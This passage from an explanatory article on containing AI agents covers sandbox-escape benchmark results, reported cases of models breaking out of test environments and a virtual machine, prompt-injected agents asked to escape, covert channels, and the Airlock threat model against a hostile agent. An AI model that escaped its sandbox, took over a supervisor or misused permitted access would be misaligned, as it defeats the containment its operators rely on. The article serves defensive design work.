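Because the researchers put a weakness in every container, the results don't measure how likely a model is to escape from a carefully configured container on an updated kernel. The five kernel flaws became public between 2016 and 2022. The benchmark deliberately excludes undiscovered flaws, so it can't measure how well a model finds new ones.

Nobody monitored the runs for attacks, and a crash that only ended a run would probably alert a real administrator. However, the agents were simple, and Marchand and colleagues expect that web search or better planning could improve the results.

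The prompt told each model that it was helping an ethical security company and had permission to do whatever the challenge needed. The results therefore measure a model's ability to attack its sandbox, not how often it would do so in response to a stranger's instruction in a source file comment.

Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends using at least a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary rights.

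### Counting kernel flaws in 2026

Linux had 2,308 CVEs (numbered public records of security flaws) in the first half of 2026, more than any other vendor, according to Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That’s a Good Thing* (2026). Google was second with 1,752. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number per kernel release, after several years at about 500, rose to around 1,000 with Linux 7.0 and over 1,500 with Linux 7.2. AI tools found most of the recent flaws.

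By September, the security company Depthfirst had counted 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published in 2026, according to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*. This total is hard to compare with the half-year figure because the two counts may use different methods.

Such numbers are a poor measure of danger. The kernel's developers have assigned their own CVEs since February 2024, and they err on the side of assigning one because almost any kernel bug might be useful in an attack. The timing of the records can also mislead. noze's *432 Linux kernel CVEs in two days* quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, who said a burst in July came from clearing a review queue that had built up over six weeks of conferences and holidays. He also expected the number of flaws found by language models to keep rising, and thought it would take at least 18 months to catch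 up.

Sultan Alsawaf, a kernel developer at the Linux distributor CIQ, used Anthropic's models to assess all 481 kernel CVEs from the first three weeks of July, at a cost of about $192. He posted the results on the security mailing list that Solar Designer runs. None of the CVEs was an industry-wide emergency, though a few were urgent for particular setups. Later passes overturned some earlier ratings, and Alsawaf warned against relying on a single pass.

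His assessment set aside some serious flaws because the kernel's developers had already fixed them, but a fix protects only the machines that have received it. The developers fixed GhostLock in April, but several long-term versions of Linux still lacked the fix in early July. For somebody running an agent, this delay matters more than the yearly total, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw.

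AI is speeding up the repairs too. Larabel reports that developers submitted nearly 20,000 changes at the start of work on Linux 7.4, compared with a more usual 15,000. Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, was glad that AI-triggered fixes arrived then instead of late in testing.

### When a steered model can also write the exploit

Until recently, a stranger who steered a coding assistant could expect little beyond the actions in P. If the model can attack the kernel, the stranger could ask it to escape the sandbox without needing to know how. The model already has a shell, so the stranger doesn't need a separate way to run code on the machine.

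Repeated attempts give a model more chances to find a flaw in the kernel, although they don't weaken a correct kernel rule. SandboxEscapeBench found that more effort generally brings more escapes.

For injected text to cause an escape, the model still has to follow it, attempt an attack, find an unpatched flaw, and exploit it without crashing anything. SandboxEscapeBench tested only the last two steps, and only with weaknesses that were guaranteed to be present. Escapes can also happen without injected text, as when OpenAI's own models got out of their test environment during the July 2026 evaluation.

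A developer who runs a capable agent should therefore plan both for the agent misusing what the policy allows and for it breaking the mechanism that enforces the policy.

### What gVisor and microVMs still have to trust

The usual response to the second failure is to put a layer between the agent and the host's kernel. gVisor, developed by Google, is an ordinary program that acts as a second kernel. It handles most of the confined program's system calls and makes a much smaller set of requests to Linux. Its users have to trust gVisor's code and the parts of Linux it still uses. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have found flaws in gVisor's network code.

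A microVM, such as Amazon's Firecracker, is a small virtual machine with few devices. The agent gets its own Linux kernel, and even if it takes control of that kernel, it still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. The hypervisor exposes far less code than a full kernel does. Depthfirst recommends microVMs for untrusted work for this reason.

On Linux, however, much of the hypervisor is usually part of the host's kernel, in a component called KVM, and researchers have found flaws there too. The host's kernel also handles the virtual machine's network traffic. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* reports a flaw in that network code that could let a virtual machine compromise its host. The kernel's developers fixed it in October 2026. In August, Dinaburg (2026) reported in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that an OpenAI model had broken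 out of an ordinary virtual machine on his computer. He concluded that people can no longer rely on such a machine to contain a sufficiently advanced agent.

Airlock tries to take the host's kernel out of the trusted computing base altogether:

| Design | What must work correctly to enforce the policy |
|---|---|
| Process sandbox or container | The host's kernel, which the agent calls directly |
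| gVisor | gVisor's own kernel, and the parts of the host's kernel that it uses |
| MicroVM | The hypervisor, the virtual devices, and the host kernel's handling of their traffic |
| Airlock | The processor and its firmware, and a second protected machine that checks the agent's requests |

All four also depend on somebody writing a suitable policy. For a capable agent today, I would choose a microVM over a container because it adds a barrier and the tools already exist. But given Dinaburg's result, I wouldn't keep anything valuable on the same host.

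### How OpenShell divides the work

Abdollahi and colleagues built Airlock around OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents. OpenShell has four main parts:

- **Gateway:** the user creates agents, provides policies and credentials, and exchanges messages with the agent through this program.
- **Supervisor:** each agent has one. It checks outgoing requests against the policy, adds credentials and opens the real connections.
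- **Sandbox:** this holds the agent and a small unprivileged process called the broker.
- **Compute driver:** this starts the supervisor and the sandbox separately, for example in two containers, and blocks every network route out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor.

OpenShell's broker has a different job from Chromium's broker, which holds the user's rights. When the agent tries to open a connection, a seccomp filter intercepts the call and the broker passes it to the supervisor. The broker also applies the Landlock rules that limit which files the agent can access.

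Running the supervisor in a separate container keeps the decisions and credentials out of the agent's process. But if the two containers share a kernel, an agent that takes control of the kernel can also take over the supervisor. The agent could then change the policy, read the credentials and erase the logs.

### Airlock's two protected machines

Airlock, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, puts the agent and the supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines. The processor and its firmware protect each virtual machine's private memory from everything else on the computer, including the host's kernel and hypervisor. The prototype uses Arm's version of this technology, the Confidential Compute Architecture.

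The first machine, called the workload, contains a Linux kernel, the agent, its tools and the broker. The Airlock machine contains the supervisor, the gateway, the credentials and the file policy. The workload has no usable disk or network connection of its own. It has one channel for network requests and another for files, and the Airlock machine handles both.

Suppose Ana's agent wants to upload a change to code.example:

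1. The agent tries to open a connection, and the broker sends the request to the Airlock machine.
2. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of web request against Ana's policy.
3. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor opens the connection from the Airlock machine.
4. The agent has only a fake credential. The supervisor replaces it with the real one and relays the data.

If the agent takes control of the workload's kernel, it can remove the Landlock rules and bypass the broker, but it still has to send its requests to the Airlock machine, which treats them all as untrusted. The file checks work the same way, so they apply to every process in the workload, including the broker. The firmware fixes which machines may share memory, and neither the workload nor the host can change this later.

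The Airlock machine also keeps a log, which it copies to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until the ledger has recorded it. An attacker who later takes over the Airlock machine can write false entries from then on but can't rewrite earlier ones, though the last few seconds of file activity may be missing.

### Airlock's threat model

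Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the attacker may control the agent from the start and can take over the workload's kernel. They also assume that the host's operating system and hypervisor may be hostile and may cooperate with the agent. This attacker is much stronger than the one in Sandlock's threat model, which excludes kernel flaws.

Airlock's security depends on the processor, the firmware (including the additions made for Airlock) and everything in the Airlock machine. That machine also runs Linux, so the design still relies on a Linux kernel, but it gives the agent two narrow channels to that kernel instead of the full set of system calls. A flaw in the code behind either channel could still let the agent through.

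The threat model excludes physical attacks, denial of service and flaws in the protected hardware. Covert channels remain possible. For instance, an agent that cooperates with a hostile host could signal to it through the timing of certain device requests. Even if the agent reached the network by some other route, it couldn't take the user's credentials, because they never enter the workload.

### What the separation costs

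No commercial processor with Arm's technology was available when Abdollahi and colleagues did their tests. They measured speed on a small development board that imitates it in software, so the results are approximate. They ran 12 agent tasks six times each on Airlock and on OpenShell running in a single confidential machine. For the message round trips, the baseline was two ordinary processes exchanging data inside one such machine, without OpenShell:

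| Measurement | Baseline in one machine | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a whole task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s |
| Part spent on local work | 15.5 s | 20.7 s |
| One local tool call | 1.04 s | 1.28 s |
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 35.3 µs | 30.9 µs |
| Round trip for a 256 KB message | 171.8 µs | 374.5 µs |

Local work took 33% longer, but whole tasks took only 7% longer because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the language model. The outside ledger added another 4%, raising the average to 95.0 seconds. The comparison leaves out the overhead of moving from an ordinary container to a confidential machine.

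Some operations slowed down much more. The channel between the machines carried 51 to 70% less data per second than a local connection inside one machine. Most file operations lost no more than 14% of their speed, but writes that had to reach the disk before the program continued lost 35%. This would slow down a database that saves every change immediately more than it would a typical coding agent.

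Airlock's tests covered speed and whether the parts worked together, and the evaluation reports no attempt to attack the prototype. The case for its security rests on an analysis of the design. That analysis is good, especially for credentials, but outside testing would make the case much stronger.

### Permitted actions

Airlock would not stop a steered agent from uploading Ana's customer list to a stranger's project on code.example. Her policy permits every step, so the supervisor would approve the connection and relay the data. The ledger would keep a tamper-proof record of the connection, but not of what the agent sent.

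This is permitted misuse, and stronger hardware doesn't prevent it. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude misuse of authorized services from Airlock's guarantees and write that the guarantee "does not establish the intent of policy-permitted actions".
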